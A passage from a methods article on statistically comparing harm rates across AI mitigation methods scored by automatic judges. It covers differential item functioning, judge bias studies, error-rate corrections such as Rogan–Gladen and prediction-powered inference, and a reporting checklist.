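Evaluators can apply the same approach to a judge's instructions. Sachdeva and Boudol had language models rate the same comments once with the questions in the usual order and once in reverse, then compared each model's severity between the two orders. Since the comments did not change, any shift in severity beyond the model's random variation had to come from the order.

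### Repeated prompts

The Mantel–Haenszel calculation treats every output as independent, but toxicity benchmarks often collect many outputs per prompt. If a prompt about a murder trial leads the model to write court reports, and the classifier wrongly flags court reports as toxic, it may make the same mistake on 25 outputs.

If each prompt has m outputs and the classifier's errors on them have a correlation of ρ, n outputs carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the 350 outputs per method in the worked example came from 14 prompts with 25 outputs each, and ρ were 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 60 independent outputs. The test statistic would fall from 16 to about 3, which is no longer significant. Using the same prompts for both methods recovers some of the lost information, because a prompt that leads to classifier errors under one method will often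 do so under the other.

The usual solution is to resample whole prompts. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the outputs from both methods for each one, recalculates the odds ratio, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread gives a confidence interval that accounts for the repeated use of each prompt. Using more prompts with fewer outputs each is better still. Running a judge several times on one output reduces the judge's random variation but doesn't add outputs.

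### Multiple tests and sample size

Comparing six methods in pairs across five harm categories takes 75 tests. At the 5% level, an invariant classifier would fail about four of them by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of exam questions show DIF, a sizeable proportion of those results could be false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below 0.0007. The effect in the worked example would still be significant, but many smaller effects would not, so it is better to decide in advance which few comparisons matter.

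Paek's simulations show roughly how large a sample a single test needs. Each group took a 41-question exam, and the table shows how often the likelihood-ratio test detected DIF in one question.

| DIF in the question | 100 per group | 300 per group | 500 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10 points on average | 39% | 80% | 95% |
| Uniform, about 6 points on average | 17% | 39% | 55% |
| Non-uniform, 8 points on average | 32% | 71% | 89% |

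A few human ratings per output will usually be a noisier matching variable than 41 exam questions, so these figures are probably optimistic for toxicity. Finding no DIF with 100 outputs per method is very weak evidence that none exists.

In very large samples, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the size of DIF as well as its significance. However, the ETS categories are too lenient for comparing modern models, because they treat an odds ratio of 1.5 as negligible when it would raise a flag rate from 10% to 14%. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 900 matched outputs from each method.

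Comparing differential item functioning (DIF) with the gap the evaluator wants to report is more useful than testing whether DIF is significant. If method B's flag rate is 3 points lower than A's, the evaluator needs a confidence interval that excludes a DIF of 3 points in B's favour. An interval from −1 to +1 points would support the claim that B is less toxic, but one from −5 to +5 would not, even though the test would find no significant DIF.

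## What have psychometric tests of automatic raters found?

Researchers have begun to run invariance tests on language models that rate text. So far they have mostly compared texts about different social groups, or automatic raters with human ones, rather than outputs from different mitigation methods. But their results show that a rater can agree well with people overall while scoring some texts by a different standard.

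### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate social media comments with the Measuring Hate Speech survey, whose human ratings set the scale. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human, but by very different amounts. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the next more hateful answer were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52), so switching to a more capable judge may by itself lower hatefulness scores.

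If one judge scores every method, it matters little whether that judge is consistently too strict or too lenient. It matters more if the judge's strictness changes with the question or the text. The researchers tested for both.

In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model was significantly more or less strict than it was overall. All nine models were more likely than expected to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to label it dehumanising or a call for violence or genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it as dehumanising its target, compared with two of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe questions literally but apply the label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a targeted group. A model's apparent strictness may therefore depend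 on which of these questions the evaluator asks.

The second test covered nine models and 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group were significant. Relative to the human scale, all nine models had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims than for other comments. Most had a higher threshold for comments targeting gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold and the less capable ones a lower threshold, so switching from one model to another could reverse the bias.

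These counts are well above what chance would produce. Sachdeva and Boudol don't state which significance level the counts are based on, but even at p < 0.1, the loosest level they mark, chance alone would give about 9 of the 90 and 13 of the 126. The question results come from only 70 comments, compared with 5,990 for the target-group results.

### Why the rankings still agree

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the nine models' ratings alone. Its scores for the 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the scores from human ratings. The models therefore put the comments in nearly the same order as people did, even though most of the target-group terms were significant.

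Both results can hold because the comments differ so much from one another. They range from supportive remarks to calls for genocide, and a modest shift for one target group seldom moves a comment past many others. Suppose the models' score for a comment is θ + b, where θ is the human-based score and b is an unrelated error. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

1 / √(1 + r²)

where r is the standard deviation of b divided by that of θ. If r is 0.15, the correlation is 0.99. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one, 0.916 corresponds to an r of about 0.44. The errors could therefore be almost half as spread out as the comments themselves. Some of this is ordinary noise, since many human scores rest on only a few raters, but there is plenty of room for systematic shifts too.

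Combining nine models also hides some of their differences. If one model is too strict about a group and another too lenient, their errors partly cancel, so the correlation describes the panel rather than any single model. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* points out that other shifts may be real but have almost no effect on total scores.

However, a shift too small to noticeably change the ranking of individual texts can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose methods A and B each produce 1,000 outputs, and toxicity has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. B's outputs are truly more toxic by 0.2 on average, but the judge's threshold is 0.3 higher for B's style. The judge's scores would still correlate at 0.997 with true toxicity across the 2,000 outputs, but B would appear less toxic than A by 0.1 on average.

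A judge with high rank agreement can therefore find the worst texts in a collection and order methods whose true averages differ by much more than any plausible shift. It can't reliably order two methods with similar averages unless the evaluator has estimated the shift between them.

### One sentence about seven groups

Social media comments about different groups also differ in other ways, which the Rasch model can only partly adjust for. Wang and Song avoided this problem by changing nothing but the name of the group in each HateCheck template. Hy4 Preview's gap of 8.3 percentage points in missed hateful statements about women, and DeepSeek Flash's gap of 4.4, are excess errors. For a group g, the excess error is

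Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σ_t [e_tg − (1/6) Σ_(h≠g) e_th]

Here T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model mislabels the version of template t about group g, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the other six groups. A template adds 1 to the total for women if the model mislabels only the version about women, 5/6 if it also mislabels one other version, and −1/6 if the only version it mislabels is about another group. Every group appears in every template, so a group can't get a higher score just because its sentences are harder.

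A model can have a balanced accuracy above 0.95 and still have a clear gap for one group. For example, a model that missed only the version about women in 27 of the 325 hateful templates, and made no other mistakes, would have an excess error of 8.3 points. But it would have missed only 27 of 2,275 hateful sentences, or 1.2%, which would lower its balanced accuracy by 0.6 points.

Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt reduced the excess from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include reductions of about 4 points, so the definition may have helped a little.

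One objection is that changing the group can change what a sentence conveys. DeepSeek treated a threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual, but labelled the same threat hateful for all six other groups. This distinction may be partly defensible, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. This defence does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also failed to label hateful.

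### What the models' stated reasons can establish

Wang and Song used automatic text patterns to find model explanations that denied an attack on a group or described the sentence as personal. This table compares explanations for statements about women that the model missed with those for versions about other groups that it labelled correctly.

| Model | Templates with a missed statement about women | Missed statements: reason denies or personalises | Correct versions: reason denies or personalises |
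|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 30 | 73% | 4% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 16 | 56% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 | 67% | 6% |

Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Much of this contrast may follow from the labels. A model that has called a sentence non-hateful has to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that the sentence doesn't attack a group. Hy4 gave this type of reason for 60% of the statements about immigrants that it missed, so the pattern is not specific to women. The prompt also listed the label first and the reason last, so unless a model reasoned before replying, it had probably chosen the label before it wrote the reason.

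Hy4's stated reasons are still useful for forming hypotheses. If it makes errors because it treats "women like you" as a remark about one person, rewriting the sentence to name women as a group should reduce them. That experiment would test the cause without relying on the model's own explanation.

### Judges' consistency and the cases they find hard

Other researchers have used item-response models, the family that includes the Rasch model, to study judges of general quality. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven judges gave stable measurements when the prompt contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The judges rated summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images. No judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o was acceptably consistent when rating a summary's relevance, factual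 consistency and fluency, but not its coherence.

The researchers also distinguished judges that use a different scale from judges that measure a different construct. They grouped items by human score and plotted the median quality that each judge's ratings implied for each group. For summary coherence, every judge's median rose with the human scores, though at different rates, a difference that rescaling might correct. For the quality of edited images, some judges' medians flattened or fell as the human scores rose, which suggests that those judges were responding to something other than what the human scores measured.

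An evaluator could draw the same plot for toxicity, with a separate line for each mitigation method. Parallel lines at different heights would indicate uniform differential item functioning (DIF). A flat line for one method would suggest that the judge's scores no longer track toxicity in that method's output. Choi, Park and colleagues propose DIF analysis as a way to test for biases towards longer answers or a judge's own writing, but they did not run these tests.

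Different cases may be difficult for automatic judges and people to rate, even when the two groups largely agree about quality. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 small open-weight judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. They fitted separate Rasch models to the human and automatic ratings, then measured how far each summary's ratings fell from the model's predictions. A large average distance means that the summary was difficult for those raters in a way that their general strictness doesn't explain.

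The judges' quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the human estimates, but the correlation for difficulty was only 0.09. Comparing only the seven largest judges with the three expert raters raised the quality correlation to 0.69 but left the difficulty correlation at 0.09. Noise may partly explain the low difficulty correlations, because a difficulty estimate from three or eight people is imprecise.

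Cong and colleagues also split the results by the type of system that wrote each summary, and that split is closer to a comparison of mitigation methods. They called a case hard if its distance was above the median for that set of raters.

| Type of summary | Hard for people | Hard for the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive (copies sentences from the article) | 38.9% | 51.8% |
| Abstractive (writes new sentences) | 53.7% | 49.4% |

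People rated the copied sentences more consistently than the other outputs, while the automatic judges rated them slightly less consistently. The measure doesn't distinguish ratings that were too high from ratings that were too low, so it can't show which type of system benefited. The result does suggest that validating a judge on one type of output may not reveal how erratic its ratings are on another.

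A panel of judges would not necessarily catch such problems. In Wang and Song's experiment, all four models mislabelled the same 26 texts. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 3. Most of these texts abused an individual or a group that HateCheck does not class as protected, so the models all appear to apply a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark does. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models also agreed with one another more than people did on the overall hate speech question (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 against 0.66), but agreement can come from shared training as well as accuracy.

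Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to identify a panel's unreliable verdicts without human labels. Their risk score combines the panel's uncertainty, how far each judge departs from what the others predict, and how sensitive each judge is to changes such as swapping the order of two answers. On one set of chatbot answers, the majority vote was wrong 34% of the time overall, but 20% in the half of cases with the lowest risk scores. But if every judge favoured apologies regardless of the order or rubric, all three signals could stay low and the score would miss the bias.

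### Human raters are not an invariant standard either

Human ratings are the reference for most of these results, but people differ in how they rate hate speech. Sang and Stanton tested this with factor analysis, using the statements about posts that they had written with experts. After they removed those that fitted poorly, 13 statements covering five aspects of hate speech remained. They then compared the 143 annotators aged 18 to 33 with the 27 who were older.

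Constraining the loadings and intercepts to be equal in both age groups did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.36 and p = 0.82). Only the last constraint, equal error variances, clearly did (p = 0.00003). The test found a difference in how scattered the two groups' answers were, but no evidence that the groups gave different average answers to equally hateful content. Sang and Stanton conclude that older people hold different beliefs about violent and accusatory posts, which goes further than this result supports. With only 27 older annotators and two posts, the study had little chance of detecting a moderate difference in intercepts.

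The signs of non-invariance were somewhat stronger for personality. Annotators high and low in conscientiousness had different intercepts on the statements about violence, but the p-value was 0.047 and this was one of many tests.

Better evidence that raters differ comes from work that these researchers cite. Sang and Stanton describe an experiment by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with more anti-Black prejudice were more likely to see hate speech against Black people as free speech and less likely to see it as a hate crime. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier research in which people labelled comments differently when the comments targeted their own group.

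A different set of annotators could therefore produce a different reference scale. When a language model has a lower threshold than the human scale for comments targeting Muslims, the model may be too strict, or the annotators may have underrated those comments.

### The missing test of mitigation methods

No published study appears to have fitted an invariance model with mitigation method as the grouping variable. The closest study compares models by developer. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed how 81 models responded to 398 harmful requests from HarmBench. Two language models had judged the responses, and a response passed only if both gave it the top score.

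The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them on their estimated tendency to refuse. When they matched models on one overall estimate, the Mantel–Haenszel test found differential item functioning (DIF) on 13 requests. They then matched models separately for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, and only one request still showed DIF. The cut-off gave each set of tests about a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive.

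The 13 results may have appeared because the overall estimate mixes different abilities. A model's score on copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 with its score on direct requests, perhaps because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. If one developer's models do relatively well on copyright, matching models on the overall score makes those requests look unfair. But Stewart and colleagues warn that the narrower estimates can also hide real differences between developers, so the drop from 13 results to 1 does not rule out such differences.

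They also compared closed models with open-weight ones. The closed models scored much higher on average, 0.78 against 0.51, but no request showed DIF.

This study can't show whether the judges treated the developers' response styles equally. The test items are requests, and both the results and the matching variable come from the same two judges, without human labels. If the judges were equally lenient towards every response from one developer, its models would appear to refuse more often, but no single request would stand out. Developers also differ in many ways besides their mitigation methods, so even a confirmed difference in judging would not reveal its cause.

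Wang and Song's excess error, like the Rasch model's bias terms, would be easy to apply to mitigation methods, provided people confirmed that each piece of content kept its meaning when written in each method's style.

The findings about target groups apply directly only when mitigation changes whom the output is about. If hateful statements about women made up 60% of one method's harmful output and 20% of another's, Hy4's excess error of 8.3 points would make its false negative rate 3.3 points higher for the first method. If 10% of each method's output were harmful, the flag rates would differ by a third of a point, which matters only when the methods are nearly tied.

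The size and direction of these biases can't be used to estimate a judge's bias towards particular response styles. The Measuring Hate Speech collection contains comments written by people, and HateCheck consists of short test sentences. Neither was designed to represent the refusals, apologies and safety warnings that mitigation methods add to a chatbot's replies. A researcher can also change a group's name without changing the rest of a sentence, whereas a mitigation method usually changes style and content together. A judge could be too lenient towards an apologetic model even if it treats all seven HateCheck groups alike, and it could treat two mitigation methods equally despite missing hate against women.

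## What can an evaluator do when scores are not comparable?

An evaluator who knows a classifier's error rates on a method's output can work backwards from the flag rate to the true rate of harm. Rearranging the flag-rate equation gives

π = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled and the classifier has also scored.

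### Correcting each method with its own error rates

In the earlier example of plain answers and stories, the correction is exact when the evaluator uses each method's own error rates. It gives (0.352 − 0.22)/(0.88 − 0.22) = 0.20 for method A and (0.24 − 0.14)/(0.64 − 0.14) = 0.20 for method B. If the evaluator instead pools the labelled outputs from both methods, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.18.

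| | Method A (plain) | Method B (stories) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 35.2% | 24.0% | 11.2 points |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 20.0% | 20.0% | None |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 29.7% | 10.3% | About 19 points |

The pooled correction makes the false gap larger. It subtracts the same FPR from both reported rates, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides the gap by 0.58.

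Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this mistake. In the notation used here, the pooled correction misses a method's true rate by

[π(TPR − TPR₀) + (1 − π)(FPR − FPR₀)] / (TPR₀ − FPR₀)

where the subscript 0 marks the pooled rates. For method A this is 0.056/0.58, or 9.7 points too high. In their simulation of four AI agents, a correction with one shared pair of error rates never put all four in the right order in 250 attempts, even though the shared rates themselves contained no sampling error.

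Fiedler found the same problem in real data. In the biology comparison described earlier, correcting Mistral Large's verdicts with shared error rates widened Gemma's false deficit from 12.7 points to 33, and the confidence interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the new interval ran from −64 to +53 points. It was this wide because Mistral Large's verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09), and dividing by such a small difference multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

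Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the two methods' values of TPR − FPR as a warning sign. However, a difference of zero doesn't justify pooling, because the judge's error rates can still differ between methods. For example, a judge with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 30% on one method, and an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 10% on the other, has a TPR − FPR of 0.6 on both.

The formula can also give a negative estimate when the flag rate is below the estimated FPR, which is likely after good mitigation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the estimator to count similar pairs among peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. An evaluator who does this should still report the upper end of the interval, since a system with a corrected rate of zero may still produce harmful output.

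### What the labels cost

To estimate an FPR near 0.22 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 264 harmless outputs:

1.96² × 0.22 × 0.78 / 0.05² ≈ 264

That covers only one method, and a margin of error of 5 points is not very precise. An error of 5 points in the false positive rate moves method A's corrected rate by 6 points and method B's by 8. Even if the evaluator knew everything else exactly, the corrected gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points, almost as large as the 11.2-point gap that prompted the correction.

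*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) used fewer labels to compare how often six language models made unsupported claims about invented people, films and places under different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer put the rate 11.3 points higher after a confident prompt than after a neutral one. Correcting the rate separately for each prompt, using 48 labelled responses per prompt, reduced the difference to 3.2 points (interval −15 to +20). Labelling the compared responses themselves gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2 to 12). The reference labels came from another language model, so the study measures disagreement between raters, not error against human judgement.

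Harmful outputs are harder to collect than harmless ones. Estimating an FNR near 0.12 to within 5 points takes about 160 harmful outputs. If only 2% of a system's outputs are harmful, people would have to read about 8,000 random outputs to find them. Labelling only outputs that another classifier flags requires less reading but, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tends to make the FNR look too low.

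The FNR matters less when harm is rare. At a base rate of 2%, with the error rates for plain answers, a 5-point error in the FNR changes the corrected rate by 0.15 points, while the same error in the FPR changes it by 7 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can correct the flag rate without estimating either error rate. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label a random sample of a method's outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the average excess of the classifier's verdicts over the human ones:

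corrected rate = flag rate on all outputs − (flag rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

If the judge flags 35.2% of method A's outputs and people find 20% of the sample harmful, the judge's rate is 15.2 points too high and the corrected rate is 20%. For method B, the judge's rate is 4 points too high.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the flag rates on all outputs and on the sample. A good judge gets a large λ and a poor one a λ near zero, so the estimate falls back on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples even plain PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Applying their formulas to method A's judge, with 500 random labels and unlimited judge verdicts, gives these 95% margins of error:

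| Estimate | 20% of outputs harmful | 2% of outputs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.3 points | ±5.5 points |
| Plain PPI | ±3.7 points | ±3.6 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.5 points | ±1.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.9 points | ±1.2 points |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the rate people found in the 500 outputs. At a base rate of 2%, the judge adds almost nothing. Lee and colleagues give a condition under which the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, it requires accuracy above about 85% even when half the outputs are harmful, and above 98% when only 2% are.

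The two corrections depend on different assumptions about where the labels come from. PPI needs labels for a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Suppose the evaluator instead labels a set in which half the outputs are harmful. Method A's judge would flag 55% of that set, only 5 points too many, so PPI would estimate method A's true rate at 30.2% instead of 20%.

Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer from this enriched set as long as the judge's error rates on harmful and on harmless outputs are the same in the set as in the rest of the outputs. Lee and colleagues prefer it for that reason, but acknowledge that response length and style can break the assumption, so it is in doubt when a mitigation method changes style. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) likewise applies its test to two models only if the judge is equally accurate on both.

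For mitigation methods, it is therefore safer to collect fresh human labels on a random sample of each method's outputs. The sampling rate can differ between kinds of output. Ameur and colleagues recommend a randomised audit in which each output has a known chance of reaching a human rater. If the evaluator sends one unflagged output in 20 to raters, each correction they make in that group counts 20 times. Under the recommended rule, the evaluator samples most heavily where the human verdict is hardest to predict. If people would call 30% of flagged outputs and 1% of unflagged ones harmful, the evaluator would sample flagged outputs about 4.6 times as often as unflagged ones.

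In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, audits of this kind kept the largest error below 0.3 points, compared with 24.5 points for the shared correction. They also tested separate corrections for 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, which resembles correcting for style group by group. With 600 labels, only 21% of outputs fell in groups that had enough labels, and even with 4,800, only about 80% did.

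An evaluator who keeps labeling outputs until the result looks clear needs a wider confidence interval. In simulations that checked the result after each of up to 3,000 outputs, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs.

### Testing whether a method meets a fixed limit

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether harm is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a flag rate, then lowers the rate to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With a limit of 25% and method A's judge, the flag rate before that adjustment is 0.22 + 0.66 × 0.25 = 38.5%.

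Suppose the judge scores 10,000 outputs and people label 100 others, of which 20 are harmful. The allowance is about 6.5 points, so the method passes only if its flag rate is below 32.0%. Method A's flag rate is 35.2%, so it fails even though its true rate is 20%. With 1,000 human labels, the cut-off rises to 36.3% and Method A passes. However, this judge is too inaccurate for the test to be worthwhile, because a test on the human labels alone would be more likely to pass a safe method.

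The test assumes that the human-labelled and judge-labelled outputs are independent random samples from the same system. Labels from an older method or a public collection of comments don't meet this condition. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, *Noisy but Valid* found that the test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, though versions of PPI usually did better still. If methods A and B both pass by falling below 25%, an evaluator still doesn't know which is less harmful.

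### Changing the rubric, the style or the judge

Rather than correct scores afterward, an evaluator could try to prevent style from affecting them, for example by giving the judge a rubric that covers only content. The rubric could use the concrete questions suggested earlier for human raters, except where tone is part of the construct.

A judge may not follow the rubric, as Alloula and colleagues found with altered safety definitions. An evaluator should therefore test a new rubric for both invariance and sensitivity before using it.

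An evaluator can also have a language model rewrite every output in one neutral style before scoring. Eiras and colleagues restyled responses to expose judges' errors, and restyling could in principle also remove stylistic differences between methods. But the rewriting model may soften or omit harmful passages. Suppose 20% of the outputs from each method are harmful, and rewriting removes the harm from 10% of method A's harmful outputs and 30% of method B's, because method B's instructions are embedded in stories and harder to extract. Then 18% of method A's rewritten outputs and 14% of method B's are harmful, so even a perfect judge would report a false gap of 4 percentage points.

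Rewriting also removes the evidence of rudeness, if that is the construct being measured. Confirming that it kept the content requires human labels, which could often be used to correct the scores directly instead.

A panel of judges is easier to set up, but the juries that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested still favoured apologies, and the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made many of the same mistakes as one another. Voting can also widen a difference between methods. Ameur and colleagues point out that when verdicts are independent, a majority vote raises accuracies above 50% and lowers those below it. If each judge catches 80% of harmful plain answers and 40% of harmful stories, a majority vote of three independent judges catches about 90% of the plain answers and 35% of the stories.

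Agreement among a panel of judges can't replace labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without assumptions about how the judges' errors depend on one another, their verdicts alone are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%. To narrow that range, an evaluator needs outside evidence about the judges' accuracy.

### Anchor items and direct human comparison

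An evaluator who has several scores for each output, and trusts a few of them to be comparable across methods, can keep the rest by using partial invariance. The factor model holds the loadings and intercepts of the trusted scores, called anchor items, equal across methods and lets the others differ. If a judge scores method B's outputs 0.10 too low, the model gives that judge a lower intercept for B, so the bias no longer counts as a difference in toxicity.

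The estimated difference between the methods depends entirely on the anchors. If both anchors also score B's outputs 0.05 too low, and each anchor's score rises by 0.5 per unit of toxicity, the model will underestimate B's toxicity by 0.1 units, no matter how many outputs the evaluator collects.

The simplest alternative is to have people rate outputs from both methods on the same prompts, without knowing which method produced each output. This avoids the classifier's errors and is practical when the difference is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful output from 20% to 10%, an evaluator needs about 200 outputs per method. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% with the same probability takes about 2,300 per method.

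Asking raters which of two outputs is safer uses ratings more efficiently, but they can choose one just because it is slightly more polite. Collecting three ratings per pair, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did, reduces random mistakes but does not correct a preference for apologies that all three raters share.

### Sensitivity analysis without labels

An evaluator with no labels can still report how wrong the classifier would have to be for the claimed improvement to disappear. As in the earlier condition for a reversed ranking, the reported gap between two equally harmful methods is

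p_A − p_B = (FNR_B − FNR_A)π + (FPR_A − FPR_B)(1 − π)

Suppose a mitigation method lowers the classifier's flag rate from 8% to 5%, and the evaluator thinks the true toxicity rate could be 4% for both versions of the model. Either of two changes alone would explain the whole drop: a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points lower on the new version's output, or a false negative rate 75 points higher. The evaluator should repeat the calculation for other plausible base rates.

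Evidence from similar outputs can help show whether a 3.1-point difference is plausible. In a small experiment by Eiras and colleagues, switching from plain prose to stories lowered three judges' false positive rates by 6 to 8 points. In Crayton's data, the false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, even though the scorer's overall F1 score (a common summary of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) was 0.916. That range is uncertain, and the differences among the six rates were not statistically significant. An improvement that a 3-point difference could erase is therefore fragile unless the evaluator has evidence that the two versions are very similar in style.

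A stricter analysis lets both error rates vary up to a maximum. If a classifier catches at least a share a of harmful outputs and passes at least a share b of harmless ones, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that the true rate lies between (p + b − 1)/b and p/a, cut off at 0 and 1, where p is the reported rate. When two methods are compared using these bounds, the ranking is certain if the reported gap is larger than e and no error rate on either method exceeds e. The 11.2-point gap between plain answers and stories would settle the ranking only if every error rate were below 11.2%, but the HarmBench classifier's rates were between 12% and 36%.

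The evaluator can't learn e from the same scores, so it has to come from human labels on similar outputs or from a limit set and justified in advance. For panels of judges, Ameur and colleagues advise showing how the result changes with the assumption and not declaring a winner. Their advice applies equally well here when the evaluator has neither labels nor a justified limit.

Human or other reference labels need a similar check. In one of Crayton's comparisons, the reference rater's labels showed a 2.3-point difference between two prompts, but changing 7 of the 600 labels would have erased it. Two raters disagreed on almost 5% of all labels.

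### What a report comparing mitigation methods should state

Fiedler and Crayton both propose reporting checklists. Adapted to mitigation methods, and combined with the points above, they come to the following:

- The definition of harm for each category, and which features of style should not affect the verdict.
- The scoring conditions listed earlier, such as the classifier's version and prompt, with confirmation that they were the same for every method.
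- The raw flag rate for each method, even if the main result uses corrected rates.
- How the evaluator chose outputs for human labelling, how many came from each method, and whether raters knew which method wrote them. Outputs chosen because they are difficult can reveal errors but can't give overall error rates without weighting.
- For each method, the number of harmful and harmless outputs that the classifier flagged and passed, with intervals for both error rates. One overall accuracy figure is not a substitute.
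- The corrected difference between methods, the name of the correction, and an interval that includes uncertainty from the labels and from repeated prompts.
- The smallest difference in error rates that would erase the improvement, and the evidence that the real difference is smaller.

The report should also state in advance what result would support its claim. Crayton suggests keeping a claim if it passes every check, weakening it if the checks support only its direction, rejecting it if reliable labels on the same cases contradict it, and setting it aside if the labels are inconclusive. In the case with the fragile 2.3-point difference, the automatic scorer had reported 9.3 points. The reference rater's interval included zero, so Crayton withheld the claim that the prompt had any effect.
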